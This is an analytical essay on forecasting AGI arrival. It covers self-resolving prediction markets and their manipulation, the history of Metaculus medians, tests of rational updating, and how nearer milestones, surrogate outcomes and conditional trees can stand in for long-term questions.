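The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed markets that settle without reference to the truth in his 2007 book *Predictocracy*. Peter McCluskey criticised the idea on his blog the following year, and returned to it in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024), prompted by Srinivasan and colleagues' design. If a market pays out according to its own price at some point, a manipulator can buy until the price is where he wants it. Other traders may have no reliable reward for selling to him, as they would in an ordinary market when the answer came out, because the price he has set could become the answer.

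Suppose the forecasters' honest estimate is 40% and a manipulator moves the market to 80%. At $100 a unit, a trader who moves it back to 40% makes $38.19 if the last forecast is 40% and loses $33.48 if it is 80%. She should undo the whole push only if she thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the last forecast will be 40%. In an ordinary market with the same scoring, she would expect to make $38.19 by correcting the price, whatever other traders did later, though she might have to wait until 2040 to be paid.

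Random stopping is a good defence against a manipulator who acts once. If the market has a 0.4% chance of stopping after each report, he can't time his report to be the last, and it is unlikely to be the last by chance. Other forecasters can expect to be paid for correcting him, because they can expect later forecasters to correct him too. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest averaging the last several forecasts, which would reduce the effect of one bad report at the end.

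But it is a weak defence against someone who reports repeatedly. In the model each person reports only once, but on a real platform one person might have many accounts. If he answers every honest report of 40% with one of 80%, he will make the last report about half the time. The honest traders' average reward for each correction then falls from $38.19 to $2.36, and each of his own reports costs him only $2.36 on average. If he submits two reports of 80% for every honest one, he will be last two-thirds of the time. He will then make almost $10 on each report, so he can profit even if he has no other reason to want a high price.

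An organiser could stop one person from doing this alone by checking identities and allowing one report per person, but a group of friends could still do it together. Another option in the same paper is to reserve the last *k* places for forecasters the organiser trusts. This answers McCluskey's objection better than random stopping, because traders would know that a manipulator couldn't set the final price. But the market would then be a forecast contract on an expert panel, with the panel's costs and opportunities for cheating.

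### What carries over to AGI

The theory works because the last forecaster nearly knows the answer. If 45 people have independent clues that are each right 70% of the time, someone who has seen all the clues will usually be more than 99.9% sure of the right answer, so one false report hardly matters by then.

Nothing like this happens with AGI. The Metaculus crowd is large and still very unsure. Even if its members shared everything they knew and reasoned perfectly, they might still put AGI by 2040 at 40%, because the answer depends partly on research that nobody has done yet. Adding more forecasters could not make them nearly certain, so the last forecast could at best show what today's evidence supports.

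That would still be useful, and a self-resolving market might produce it if people made independent mistakes in reading the evidence. But AGI forecasters often rely on the same public material. Suppose five people base their forecasts on one essay whose conclusion has a 70% chance of being right. A sixth person who starts at 50% and treats their reports as five independent clues would move to 98.6%. If she knew they had all read the same essay, she would move only to 70%.

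If the essay contains an error that nobody notices, reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets will both reward people for repeating it. Suppose it has raised everyone's forecast from 40% to 60%, and one trader finds the mistake. If she moves the market back to 40%, she loses $8.11 if the last forecast is 60%, but gains $8.11 if she convinces later forecasters and the last forecast is 40%. An organiser could help by letting people publish their reasons with their forecasts, but her payment would still depend on persuading others rather than on being right.

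Private evidence has a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But suppose an engineer knows about an unpublished failure inside an AI lab, and each person on the other team has a 0.1% chance of finding out. Then there is about a 95% chance that none of them will know, so using the information would probably lower her score. In a sequential market, she could at least pass it on through her report, if others took it seriously.

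The organiser could also settle some of the bets on whether AGI actually arrives. Suppose the market has a 5% chance of stopping each month and pays in full if AGI arrives first. At the constant rate of 10% a year used earlier, AGI would end the market about 15% of the time. Traders would see about twenty months of new AI results on average, which would give them evidence to correct shared errors.

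This check would work in only one direction, however, because before 2040 events could prove high forecasts right but not low ones. Someone who pushed the price down would risk a large loss, with no comparable risk for someone who pushed it up. A question with an earlier deadline could be settled either way, but it would have to be about a nearer milestone than AGI by 2040.

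## Have published AGI forecasts moved as good forecasts should?

A contract that pays on a later forecast is only as good as that forecast. Metaculus opened its "weakly general" question in January 2020 and its "general" one that August, so forecasters have had about six years to revise their predictions publicly. The table gives the median date on each question, with the number of forecasters in brackets where known.

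| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| March 2022 | about 2042 (284) | – |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 (354) | – |
| Spring 2023 | mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| Undated, before February 2025 | October 2027 (1,523) | July 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (1,499) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (1,663) | – |
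| August 2025 | April 2027 (1,674) | July 2032 (1,741) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 (1,700) | June 2033 (1,800) |
| December 2025 | – | May 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 (1,800) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (1,700) | February 2033 (1,900) |
| July 2026 | August 2028 (1,800) | October 2032 (1,900) |
| Latest, after July 2026 | September 2027 (1,800) | November 2030 (1,900) |

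The early figures come from people who recorded them at the time. The February 2021 figure is from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Astral Codex Ten. The middle half of the crowd's forecast then ran from 2029 to 2059. The following year, Leong (2022) reported the fall to 2036 in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and commenters added the earlier low and high. Leong wrote only of "the first AGI", but one commenter described the test as four tasks that AI had almost solved, a description that fits the "weakly general" question better than the one with the model car. The 2023 figures are rounded and come from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

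Most of the later figures come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, and a copy's contents can be older than the date it was saved. Two copies saved on 22 February 2025 give different medians for "general" AI. The page for the "weakly general" question gives July 2032, while Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives April 2030. The survey of AGI markets from that month put the date in mid-2030, so the July 2032 figure must be older. Another copy, saved in October 2025, shows 1,421 forecasters, although Metaculus had already counted 1,741 in August.

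The copies from the summer of 2026 probably date from different weeks, which would explain why they seem to conflict. In June, Metaculus showed 617 comments on the "weakly general" question and a median of June 2028. The exact date of the copy with the September 2027 median is unknown, but it shows 682 comments, so it is later. It is almost certainly later than the July copy too, because otherwise users would have posted 65 comments in about five weeks, about eight times the rate of the previous eight months.

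The medians have moved a long way in both directions. The "weakly general" date moved about 22 years earlier between October 2021 and spring 2023, then three years back. Extrapolating the fall would have worked badly. In the 2023 post, a straight line through the "general" forecasts showed the date coming 5.5 years closer each year, so that it would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through only the forecasts since 2022 gave 31 October 2023. By the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median was June 2033.

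### How much movement is too much?

A good forecaster who receives surprising news should change their forecast a lot, so large swings aren't necessarily a fault. Augenblick and Rabin's test allows for this by comparing the sum of squared changes in a probability *p* with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is measured as *p*(1 − *p*). For a good forecaster, the two should be equal on average.

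In the earlier example, an AI lab's test will move the crowd's forecast from 40% to either 60% or 20%, with equal chances. The movement, or squared change, is 0.2² = 0.04 either way. Uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It stays at 0.24 if the forecast rises to 60% and falls to 0.16 if the forecast drops to 20%, for an average of 0.20. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore 0.04, the same as the movement.

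The general proof is short. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

A rational forecaster's expected *q* is *p*, so the right side averages zero. It is positive whenever the forecast moves towards 50%, so people who overreact tend to fail the test.

Trying this on Metaculus requires the probability of AGI by a fixed date. The site publishes the dates by which the crowd gives AGI a 25% and a 50% chance. If the probability is spread evenly between those two dates, the crowd's chance of "general" AI before 2030 has moved roughly as follows.

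| Date of forecast | 25% date | Median | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | 48% |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | 36% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | 32% |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | 30% |
| Latest | March 2028 | November 2030 | 42% |

The squared changes add up to about 0.031, but uncertainty fell by only 0.006, from 0.250 to 0.244, so the crowd's forecast moved about five times as much as the fall in uncertainty justified. This result depends on the last reading. If the series had stopped in June 2026, the movement would have been 0.016 and the fall in uncertainty 0.040, and the crowd would have looked too slow to update.

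The equality holds on average over many questions, and a single series can stray far from it by luck. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total movement above 2.69 has at most a 5% chance if the forecaster is rational. From numerical work, they suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. The Metaculus crowd would have to go from 30% to 42% and back about 45 times to reach even that. Their main test pools many series, and as a rule of thumb they want a total movement of at least 3, which would take about a hundred questions like this one. (Missing the readings in between does no harm to the test, though it leaves less to go on.)

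The question also hasn't resolved. If "general" AI arrives next year, the jump from 42% to 100% will add 0.34 to the movement, more than ten times all the movement in the table. If it doesn't arrive and the forecast falls to zero in small steps, the remaining movement could be tiny.

We can't test whether AGI forecasts have moved as good forecasts should from median dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however wild, could come from a rational forecaster who sees a small chance of some extreme outcome. Unlike a date, a probability has to stay between zero and one, which limits how often it can make large swings. The median date can also drift even when the crowd is rational.

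### News and the passing of time

Because the statistics are inconclusive, the reasons for each move matter more. One of the clearest cases is from May 2022, when DeepMind announced Gato, a single AI model that could both chat and play video games. In the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), the Metaculus forecaster David Johnston explained that he had moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that did both, as the question required.

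That was a sensible reaction to the question, but it mostly reflected news about the checklist. He learned from Gato that researchers were interested in combining these particular skills, which matters much less for predicting when a system could do most people's jobs. Kokotajlo argued in the same discussion that the Metaculus crowd should have moved earlier, since Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. If Kokotajlo was right, someone who had read those papers could have predicted which way the crowd's forecast would move.

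In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Product launches and test scores give AGI forecasters weak evidence nearly every week. If forecasters behaved like the people in the experiment, they would change their forecasts too much in quiet months and too little when an important result arrived.

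Some moves have no obvious news behind them. The "weakly general" median went from 2036 to 2047 during 2021, yet one reader of the 2023 post recalled that much research that year suggested that making AI models bigger would keep improving them. The same reader couldn't think of an event around December 2021 that would explain why the forecasts then started getting earlier. Another reader suggested that the reversal came in early 2022, and that the data were too noisy to date it to a month.

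The expected date can also move without any news, simply because time passes. In October 2025 the crowd expected "weakly general" AI in October 2027, and in June 2026 it expected it in June 2028. The date moved eight months later in eight months, so the expected wait stayed at two years. A crowd that assumed a constant rate of arrival, as in the earlier example, would move its date this way. It is less reassuring that the crowd had already expected a wait of a little over two years in spring 2023.

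The effects of changes in wording are harder to trace. A forecaster who read only the easier question's old title, which used the term "Artificial General Intelligence", might well have chosen a later date than one who read the checklist. Changing the title to "weakly general" could therefore have made the median earlier without anyone changing their view of AI, but the available readings are too far apart in time to show whether it did.

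### The crowd in April 2022 was a different crowd

When Leong reported the six-year fall in 2022, he thought recent AI papers had probably caused it and took it as a reason to prepare for AGI sooner. One commenter noticed that about 60 people had joined the question in the past few days, an increase of about 20%, and wondered whether the papers had attracted people who had thought hard about them or people who were panicking along with their friends. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, found that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

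The weighting formula makes it a serious possibility that the 60 newcomers alone moved the median by six years. If they had made the 60 most recent of the 354 forecasts, they would have held about 83% of the total weight and could have caused the whole shift even if none of the other 294 people had changed their minds.

Halperin wanted to separate the old forecasters' revisions from the newcomers' first forecasts. He wrote that both would be equally informative in a real-money market, but on a forecasting site the change might just reflect who had joined. The published median combines the two groups, and nobody in the discussion had the individual forecasts. At least one existing forecaster, Johnston, also made a large revision the following month.

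Newcomers can move the median substantially even in a bigger crowd. The latest copy of Metaculus's "general" question showed about 1,900 forecasters, the same rounded figure as in June. The rounding could hide nearly a hundred newcomers, and the newest hundred forecasts out of 1,900 carry about 70% of the weight. So newcomers could also account for the median's latest fall, from October 2032 to November 2030. An organiser who wanted to write a contract on this median could ask Metaculus for a second figure that counted only people who had forecast on both dates.

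*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a combined forecast can change entirely because different people are forecasting. Following named individuals avoids this problem, since a change in one person's forecast is a change of mind. Of the forecasters the paper follows, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but all those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

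The Metaculus crowd also moved its forecast for "general" AI later during 2025, so its shift that year was probably not just due to a change in who was forecasting. In 2026 the crowd was slower than the named forecasters to reverse direction. Its median for "general" AI was still in 2033 in June, and its median for "weakly general" AI kept moving later until at least July. A trader with no special knowledge of AI might have watched the named forecasters in April, guessed that the crowd would follow, and profited by buying a forecast contract before it did. The crowd may instead have been responding to news from later in the summer.

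### Forecasters who publish their reasons

Metaculus lets users vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast, but the results are of little help. In October 2025, a Chinese war over Taiwan had the most votes on the "weakly general" question, with 27, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22. Reliable AI agents with published test results, which sounds like the most relevant of the three factors, had only one vote.

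The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, explains changes to its forecasts in regular updates. Its main forecast is for when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 the group's headline median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters, moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030.

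By August the group had changed its model more than its forecast dates. The original model relied on measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported a better model, a broader base of evidence, slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence.

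A reader who distrusts the April revision can look at the argument for it and decide whether the evidence was new, which is an advantage over a crowd median. But being able to check the argument doesn't show that the revisions were the right size. Under the movement test, forecasters are suspect if they keep changing their forecasts without becoming more confident, or keep becoming more confident without changing their forecasts. Two updates are too few to tell whether either is happening here.

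The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel started in June 2025, and according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Participants wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Because the institute can ask the same people the same question again, it can tell whether a forecast changed because people revised their views or because the panel's membership changed. It repeated a question for the first time in 2026, using one from its first survey.

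The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates than Metaculus. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The definition is stricter than Metaculus' checklist, because AI must outdo a very good professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The panelists are also partly forecasting opinion, because the outcome depends on whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

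Questions that ask people to predict others' later judgments are easy to misread. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, found an error in how it had presented one such question. The institute corrected both the announcement and the report.

The June survey also asked about METR's measurements, this time for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest such task then took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030, so the length would more than double in well under a year, then take about three more years to more than double again. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and then 8 by 2028, a milder slowdown. The experts' two answers don't fit together well, though the medians may come from different people and progress could slow. An organiser could notice this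 long before either question resolved.

The institute concluded in a separate 2026 post on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. It is harder to say whether Metaculus users have also underestimated it. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 AI questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. But the first questions about distant events to resolve are bound to be mostly those whose events came earlier than expected. Of four questions that the crowd had given a 25–50% chance of resolving by then, one had resolved, about as many as the crowd expected.

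If the experts underestimate progress, a contract on their next median forecast should trade at an earlier date than their current median. The gap should be only as large as the move toward earlier dates that traders expect from the panel by the time the next median is taken.

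## How much does a nearer milestone tell us about AGI?

A milestone contract pays on an event, so traders don't have to guess when a crowd or a panel of experts will change its mind. But someone still has to work out what the event means for AGI. Benjamin Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk from 2022, offers a way to do this. He calls the distant event L and the nearer event that stands in for it S. In his example, L is an AI having superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks fifty years later. S is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years. (AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so S or something close to it has already happened.)

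A perfect proxy S would happen if L was going to happen, and not otherwise. Tereick measures how far real milestones fall short of this with two probabilities also used to judge medical tests: sensitivity, the chance that S occurs if L will occur, and specificity, the chance that S doesn't occur if L won't.

### Counting the futures

Suppose AGI by 2040 has a 40% chance, and the milestone is an AI system passing some difficult test by 2028. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 40 with AGI by 2040 and 60 without. If the milestone has a sensitivity of 0.9, AI passes the test in 36 of the 40 futures with AGI. If its specificity is 0.5, AI also passes in 30 of the 60 futures without AGI. AGI arrives in 36 of the 66 futures with a pass, so a pass raises the chance of AGI from 40% to 55%. It arrives in only four of the other 34, so not passing by 2028 lowers the chance to 12%.

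Uncertainty, measured as before by *p*(1 − *p*), starts at 0.24 and averages 0.199 once the result is known, so the test removes about 17% of it. If the specificity were 0.8, AI would pass in only 12 of the futures without AGI. A pass would then raise the chance of AGI to 75%, a failure would lower it to 8%, and the test would remove about 47% of the uncertainty. In general, the share removed is

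(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × P(L)(1 − P(L)) / [P(S)(1 − P(S))].

A question writer can usually improve one of the two probabilities by making the other worse. With a higher pass mark, fewer systems will pass when AGI is not on the way, but some systems that are on the way to AGI will also fail. Tereick compares this trade-off to an economist's budget, in which the best available questions form a frontier and the writer has to choose a point on it. The table gives made-up figures for one test at three pass marks and for two other questions.

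| Milestone by 2028 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of AGI if it happens | Chance of AGI if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pass mark | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 12% | 17% |
| Middle pass mark | 0.75 | 0.75 | 67% | 18% | 24% |
| High pass mark | 0.5 | 0.9 | 77% | 27% | 20% |
| AGI itself | 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 38% | 6% |
| A better test | 0.9 | 0.8 | 75% | 8% | 47% |

The fourth row is a version of one of Tereick's examples. If the milestone is AGI itself at an earlier date, it can never give a false alarm, but it probably won't happen by then, in which case traders learn little. At the other extreme, a milestone that is certain to happen has perfect sensitivity, but traders learn nothing from it.

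Question writers can also combine milestones. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, points out that joining conditions with "and" can turn several weak signals into a stronger one, while "or" helps when a strong signal would miss too many relevant cases. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5, and their errors are unrelated. Using one test alone removes 17% of the uncertainty. Requiring AI to pass both lowers the sensitivity to 0.81 but raises the specificity to 0.75, and removes 30%. Requiring it to pass at least one removes 11%. Metaculus' AGI checklists join four parts with "and", but a method that beats one part may well beat the others, which would make the gain smaller.

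### Information and disagreement

Tereick wants to reward people for writing good questions, so he needs a number for how good each question is. One candidate is the value of information, the average amount by which knowing S would improve forecasts of L. Under a logarithmic score, moving from a forecast of *p* to a better-informed forecast of *q* is worth

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

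This is what a trader in the self-resolving market earned if the last forecast matched hers. The value of information is this quantity averaged over the two possible answers to S, weighted by their probabilities. It is 14% of what a forecaster would gain from learning L itself if the test has a specificity of 0.5, and 39% if the specificity is 0.8.

Another candidate measure is how much S would reduce disagreement between forecasters. Tereick had conjectured that the two measures would be equivalent, at least under some conditions, but found that they weren't. In an example of how much the measures can differ, Ana puts AGI by 2040 at 60% and Ben puts it at 20%.

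| Milestone by 2028 | Ana's P(S) | Ben's P(S) | If it happens (Ana, Ben) | If it doesn't (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty limits the training of large AI models | 50% | 50% | 45%, 5% | 75%, 35% |
| An AI runs a small business for a year | 90% | 10% | 61%, 29% | 51%, 19% |

The treaty question has more value of information. Its answer will move the average of the two forecasts from 40% today to 25% or 55%, but Ana and Ben will be 40 points apart either way. The answer to the business question will move their average only to 45% or 35%, but in both cases it will reduce the gap between them to 32 points.

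The treaty question can't be expected to bring Ana's and Ben's forecasts closer together. They give the treaty the same chance, and each one's average later forecast must equal today's, so the average gap between them must stay at 40 points. A milestone can reduce disagreement on average only if people disagree about the milestone itself. Milestones that people disagree about also make better markets, because people who agree on the price have little reason to trade.

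The choice of measure affects when the question writer gets paid. If the measure is value of information, an organiser can pay as soon as forecasters have given their probabilities, but has to choose how to combine them. If the measure is disagreement, the organiser can wait until S resolves and pay for the actual reduction in disagreement, using the conditional forecasts that people committed to beforehand.

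### What the price leaves out

Suppose the contract on S trades at 66 cents. To turn this into a chance of AGI, an observer needs two more numbers:

P(L) = P(S) × P(L given S) + P(not S) × P(L given not S).

With the 55% and 12% from the first test, the answer is 40%. A sceptic who thinks the test has little to do with AGI might use 25% and 5% and get 18%, while an optimist might use 90% and 30% and get 70%. All three can agree that 66 cents is the right price for S, and the contract will have paid out by the end of 2028 without showing which of them was right about AGI.

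An organiser could list a contract on AGI by 2040 that refunds everyone unless AI passes the test first. Its price would estimate P(L given S), but buyers would have to wait until 2040 to be paid. The organiser could instead base the payment on the Metaculus forecast a month after AI passes the test. Buyers would then be paid sooner, but the contract would have the usual problems of a forecast contract.

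Conditional probabilities that are right at first may soon need updating. Suppose the price of S jumps from 66 to 90 cents because several labs have begun to train their models on practice versions of the test. With the old conditional probabilities of 55% after a pass and 12% without one, the chance of AGI appears to rise from 40% to 50%. But the labs haven't come any closer to AGI. AI now passes in 39 of the 40 futures with AGI and in 51 of the 60 without it, so a pass raises the chance of AGI only to 43%, and the overall chance is still 40%.

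### What medicine and economics ask of a stand-in

Medical researchers have had this problem for decades. Trials that measure deaths take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, called a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. A large trial reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died over about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Irregular heartbeats had predicted death well among untreated patients, but suppressing them did not show how the drugs would affect deaths.

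The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter standard in 1989. A surrogate must predict the final outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If Z is the treatment, then

P(L given S and Z) = P(L given S).

Once doctors know the surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had shouldn't change their forecast. The heart drugs failed this test because they also harmed patients in ways that the count of irregular heartbeats didn't measure.

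For an AGI milestone, Z is whatever the lab did to reach the score. A high score clearly fails Prentice's standard, because its meaning depends on whether the lab built a more capable general system or trained a model on thousands of practice questions. A contract can narrow that difference in meaning by requiring questions kept secret from the developers, or a general-purpose model already on sale to the public. Metaculus' "weakly general" question limits SAT exams in the training data for the same reason.

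Since one surrogate rarely captures the whole effect, economists have tried combining several. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a "surrogate index" in 2019. Researchers first use data on people whose early and late results are both known to find a formula that predicts the late result from several early ones. They then apply the formula to the early results of a new experiment. In a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the early results together meet Prentice's condition, and that they predict the late result in the new group as they did in the old one.

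For AGI, researchers can't do the first step, because there is no set of past cases where some civilisations reached AGI and others didn't. They could check whether earlier benchmark scores predicted something nearer, such as how much companies later paid for AI. That would be useful evidence about the early part of the path to AGI, but people would still have to estimate P(L given S) using their own judgement.

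### Paying for an answer that nobody will check

Forecasters need a reason to think carefully about P(L given S) and to report it honestly. Tereick suggests a truth serum, which pays people based on how their answers compare with each other's. He adapts one that Radanovic and Faltings proposed in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014) for uses such as product reviews and air-quality readings.

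In their scheme, each person reports what she observed and predicts what other people observed. Part of her payment depends on how well she predicted another person's report. She also loses a point if her report matches his but her prediction differs from his by more than a set amount, since two people who saw the same thing should make similar predictions about others. A version for three or more people doesn't need a set amount. She loses the point if his report matches hers and a third person's doesn't, but the third person's prediction is closer to hers than his is.

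In Tereick's version, each forecaster gives P(S) and P(L given S). The organiser scores P(S) against the event in the usual way, then compares each forecaster with two others picked at random. The organiser penalises the forecaster if one of the two is closer to her on P(S) but the other is closer on P(L given S).

Suppose she gives S a 66% chance, and AGI a 55% chance if S happens. Of the other two people, the first says 70% and 50%, and the second says 40% and 20%. The first is closer to her on both answers, so she pays no penalty. If she had reported 30% for AGI instead of 55%, the second would have been closer on that answer, and she would have paid the penalty.

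The rule relies on people who think alike about S also thinking alike about L. Tereick justifies this by assuming that some deep fact about the world, such as the physical limits on computing, affects S, L and what each forecaster knows. Chance events, such as office politics at a lab or new regulation, can affect S and L too. Forecasters may know a little about these, but the deep fact must influence their beliefs more. In Radanovic and Faltings' original scheme, people's observations must also be independent of each other given the true state of the world. Their priors may differ, as long as people who observed the same thing end up with more similar beliefs than people who didn't. Even under these conditions, the proof shows only that honesty is best for each person if the others are honest.

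AGI forecasters may not fit these assumptions well. A forecaster might expect AI to pass nearly every test that researchers invent, but think tests have little to do with AGI. She gives S a 90% chance, and AGI a 20% chance if S happens. The organiser picks an enthusiast, who says 88% and 70%, and a doubter, who says 40% and 25%. The enthusiast is closer to her on S but the doubter is closer on AGI, so she is penalised for answering honestly. She would have avoided the penalty by reporting 50% for S. If most people who are confident about S are enthusiasts, the rule will push her towards their view, which removes the disagreement an organiser would most like to see. A lab employee who knows her company is preparing for the test has a similar problem, because her information is about S, not AGI.

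Forecasters could also agree on their answers beforehand. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, reports that many papers have found that people can game payments for matching probabilities and earn more by colluding. In Tereick's version, the real outcome of S would give them a reason to forecast S honestly. But if they all gave the same P(L given S), nobody would face a penalty as long as ties counted in their favour.

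### A ladder with three rungs

A ladder tries to shorten the leap from S to L by adding milestones in between. Suppose an organiser lists three:

- By 2028, an AI completes software projects that take a skilled person a week.
- By 2031, an AI does a remote programming job for a year.
- By 2034, AI can do most kinds of remote office work as well as people.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that AI can only reach the three milestones in order, and that missing any of them rules out AGI by 2040. The first milestone has a 90% chance. If AI reaches it, the second has an 80% chance, and if AI reaches the second, the third also has an 80% chance. If AI reaches all three, AGI by 2040 has a 70% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2040 is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 40%.

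If each of the three conditional steps is too high by a tenth of its value, the true answer is about 30%, and if each is too low by a tenth, it is about 54%. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be about seven percentage points. But someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others.

Contracts on the nearer milestones can catch some of these errors. Under these assumptions the three contracts should trade at 90, 72 and 58 cents, and dividing each price by the one before it gives the 80% steps. Traders who think a step is wrong can bet on it and collect by 2034. The final 70% step is the only one without a contract, so any error in it carries through in full to the AGI estimate, however many nearer milestones the organiser adds.

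| Rung | Chance of reaching it | Chance of AGI if reached | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long projects by 2028 | 90% | 45% | 8% |
| Programming job by 2031 | 72% | 56% | 26% |
| Most remote office work by 2034 | 58% | 70% | 50% |

The rung that pays soonest therefore removes the least uncertainty about AGI. The top rung removes half of it, but buyers have to wait about eight years to be paid, so it shares much of the trouble with long-dated contracts. Multiplying the probabilities up the ladder also leaves out routes to AGI that miss the top rung. If AGI still had a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 after AI missed that rung, the total would rise by about two percentage points.

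A tree includes these other routes by giving each milestone a "no" branch. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) illustrates this with made-up probabilities. In its example, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% by 2030 on APPS, the programming exercises that also appear in Metaculus' checklist. The chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if both happen, 8% if only the high score does, 5% if only the growth does and 1% if neither does. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 7.4%. Learning only the APPS result would raise it to 13.4% if AI reached the score, or lower it to 1.4% if it didn't.

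To compare trees, they propose an Evidence Ratio, which divides the gap between the average forecasts on two branches by the typical spread of opinion within each branch. If forecasters' estimates had a standard deviation of six points after a high APPS score and two points after a low one, the typical spread would be 4, and the gap of 12 would give a ratio of 3. A milestone scores well if it moves the average forecast a lot and forecasters agree closely afterwards. A tree that began with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series would score close to zero.

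### Conditional trees in practice

McCaslin and colleagues tried to find the best milestones for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the person's forecast. They then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise terms.

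This division of labour follows an argument Tereick also makes, that an expert can think of milestones that would never occur to an outsider, even if the outsider is better at putting probabilities on them. Eight superforecasters therefore rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings, along with guesses about the experts' views, to choose a shorter list, and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each question on it. Eleven experts rated a few questions each. The table shows the value of information for some of the questions, as a percentage of what a person would gain from learning the final answer.

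| Milestone | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique in current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
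| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI is both generally capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI passes a Turing test set for a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods a year by itself | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The questions about human-level intelligence and the Turing test were already popular on forecasting sites. For milestones due by 2030, the superforecasters found the questions from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular ones (*p* = 0.025). This isn't surprising, since the interviewers, unlike the forecasting sites, had asked for milestones that bore on extinction. But even the best 2030 question from the interviews removed less than 4% of the uncertainty.

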